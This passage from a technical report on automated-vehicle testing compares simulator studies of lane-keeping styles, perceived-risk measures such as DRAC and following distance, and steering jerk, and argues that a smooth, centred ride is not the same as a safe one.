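- The "passive" car moved to about 0.22 metres from the lane's centre, away from the truck, as the two passed. On straight road without traffic, it aimed for a point 9 centimetres to the right of the centre.
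- The "rail" car aimed for the lane's centre at all times.
- The "sportive" car cut bends, with a target of up to about 0.9 metres inside the centre in the fastest left-hand bends.
- The "replay" car repeated the participant's own earlier drive, which the researchers had recorded secretly.

| Style | Highest sideways acceleration | Relaxation (out of 10) | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
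|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.9 m/s² | 8.62 | 8.40 | 3.95 |
| Rail | 4.7 m/s² | 7.79 | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| Replay | as driven | 7.05 | 7.06 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.7 m/s² | 5.60 | 5.80 | 3.04 |

Participants found the passive car significantly more relaxing and comfortable than the rail car, although a lane-centring score would favour the rail car. They also rated the passive car better at assessing the situation (4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.94), possibly because moving over shows passengers that the car has noticed the truck. Ratings of trust and reliability were almost the same for both cars.

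The experiment does not isolate the effect of the offset, because the styles also had different acceleration limits. In a bend of 50-metre radius, the limits allow about 50 km/h for the passive car and 55 km/h for the rail car. Some of the passive car's advantage may therefore come from slower cornering. A fairer comparison would use the same speeds and accelerations and vary only the movement away from the trucks.

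The replay results also weaken the idea that an automated car should copy its owner's driving. Participants rated their own recorded driving below the rail car for comfort, relaxation and trust. People may dislike movements as passengers that they accept when they are driving. They can also drive less steadily in a simulator than on a road, so the recordings may not have been typical of the participants' real driving.

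Other evidence from simulated bends also suggests that passengers feel safer when the car responds to oncoming vehicles. They feel safer in wider lanes too, but do not want the car to cut the bend or drive close to the roadside. A suitable offset therefore depends on lane width and oncoming traffic.

A shift of 0.22 metres is small compared with the room available. For the centred car and lorry described earlier, it increases the passing gap from about 1.3 to 1.5 metres and reduces the car's clearance on the other side from 0.8 to 0.58 metres. An out-of-bound oracle would not flag this offset, but a score based on mean absolute error would penalise it.

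Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Haselberger and colleagues list about 20 related experiments on driving styles, only two of which took place on real motorways in ordinary traffic. They argue that people behave similarly in good simulators and on real roads, but evidence for this in automated-vehicle testing is limited. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* found only one study that compared people's behaviour in a real vehicle and in virtual reality.

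### Distance and required braking

He and colleagues collected ratings that show which features of a motorway encounter go with high perceived risk. They trained a neural network to predict the estimated risk from the vehicles' movements and tested it on encounters left out of its training. Its typical error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 and 2.12 for two existing formula-based models of perceived risk.

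They then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. A higher deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), a shorter distance to a neighbouring vehicle and a higher speed all tended to raise the predicted risk. The inputs' relative contributions changed during an encounter. At medium risk, DRAC, acceleration and relative speed together made up 58% of the contributions while risk was rising, but only 43% while it was stable. Spacing and the car's own speed mattered more as risk fell.

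This pattern fits the close-following clip, in which perceived risk stayed high. DRAC misses close following at equal speeds, so a tester who wants to predict how passengers feel also needs to measure distance.

The contributions describe how the network made its predictions, which may differ from what the viewers paid attention to. The viewers also watched videos and felt no movement, so the results are more informative about visible dangers, such as a vehicle cutting in, than about jerky steering or braking.

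### Steering reversals and jerk

The most direct evidence on steering reversals comes from the shared-steering experiment by George and colleagues. After each drive, the drivers rated their agreement with statements such as "I felt safe in the automated vehicle during the driving task" from 1 to 10. The researchers found no evidence that the steering reversal rate was related to perceived safety, or to ratings of trust, control, responsibility or cooperation.

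This does not rule out a relationship, because overtaking probably accounted for many of the reversals and the participants were doing the steering. They may judge their own corrections differently from those of a car that steers itself. Much of the other research on reversals is about drivers' workload and distraction, so it is only indirect evidence of how passengers feel.

George and colleagues found a possible link between jerk and perceived safety. Drivers tended to report feeling less safe on drives with more jerk (p = 0.01). This result was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not predicted it before the analysis. They tested 63 possible relationships between nine behavioural measures and seven ratings, and did not correct the exploratory results for the number of comparisons. If no real relationships existed, about three of the 63 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The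 simulator also did not move, so drivers could see jerky motion and feel the steering wheel, but could not feel the jerk.

The drivers' written comments support a more specific explanation. Some said that unnecessary jerks of the steering wheel made the system harder to understand, and that forces that opposed what they intended to do reduced their sense of control. A few such moments could affect how a whole drive feels while barely changing its average jerk or reversal rate.

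The fast and slow steering oscillations compared earlier, at 25 metres per second, show why reversals and jerk may affect passengers differently. The peak sideways acceleration is 0.27 m/s² in both, but the jerk depends on the frequency:

| Steering movement | Reversals per minute | Peak sideways jerk | Sideways swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° to each side, once a second | 120 | 1.7 m/s³ | 0.7 cm to each side |
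| 1° to each side, once every 10 seconds | 12 | 0.17 m/s³ | 68 cm to each side |

The fast movement exceeds the comfort limit of 1 m/s³ for braking, so passengers may well notice it. The slow movement would feel much smoother. Passengers looking out of the window would probably still notice the weaving, but those who are reading might not.

### From "smooth and centred" to "safe"

A developer might argue that a smooth, centred ride feels safe, and that a ride that feels safe is safe. Each step has counterexamples.

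A car travelling 5 metres behind another at 25 metres per second can stay exactly in the centre of a straight lane, with no jerk and no steering reversals, yet most passengers would find it alarming. The viewers recruited by He and colleagues rated close following as a steady risk, even without sudden movement. In a milder example from Haselberger and colleagues' experiment, passengers felt more relaxed in a car that was less well centred than the rail car.

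People can also feel safe when they are in danger. Suppose a car is travelling smoothly towards stationary traffic on a road that looks dry but is too slippery for the car to stop in time. A passenger who expects the car to brake as it would on a dry road has no reason to worry until it brakes and doesn't slow down enough.

Two results from George and colleagues' experiment also hint at a mismatch between driving measures and how safe people feel. Drivers tended to report feeling safer on drives in which the car spent longer in the oncoming lane while overtaking, although this result was also exploratory (p = 0.04). They also reported having more control when they reacted later to the automation's failure, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted (p = 0.01). A later reaction leaves less time to avoid a collision, so feeling more in control did not mean responding more safely.

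Skipping the middle step and inferring safety directly from lane centring does not work either, as Autoware's collisions with encroaching oncoming vehicles showed.

The opposite error is to treat discomfort as proof of danger. Before the final rides in their experiment, van Elburg and colleagues falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic ride more aggressive than before, and was surprised to learn that the run had not changed.
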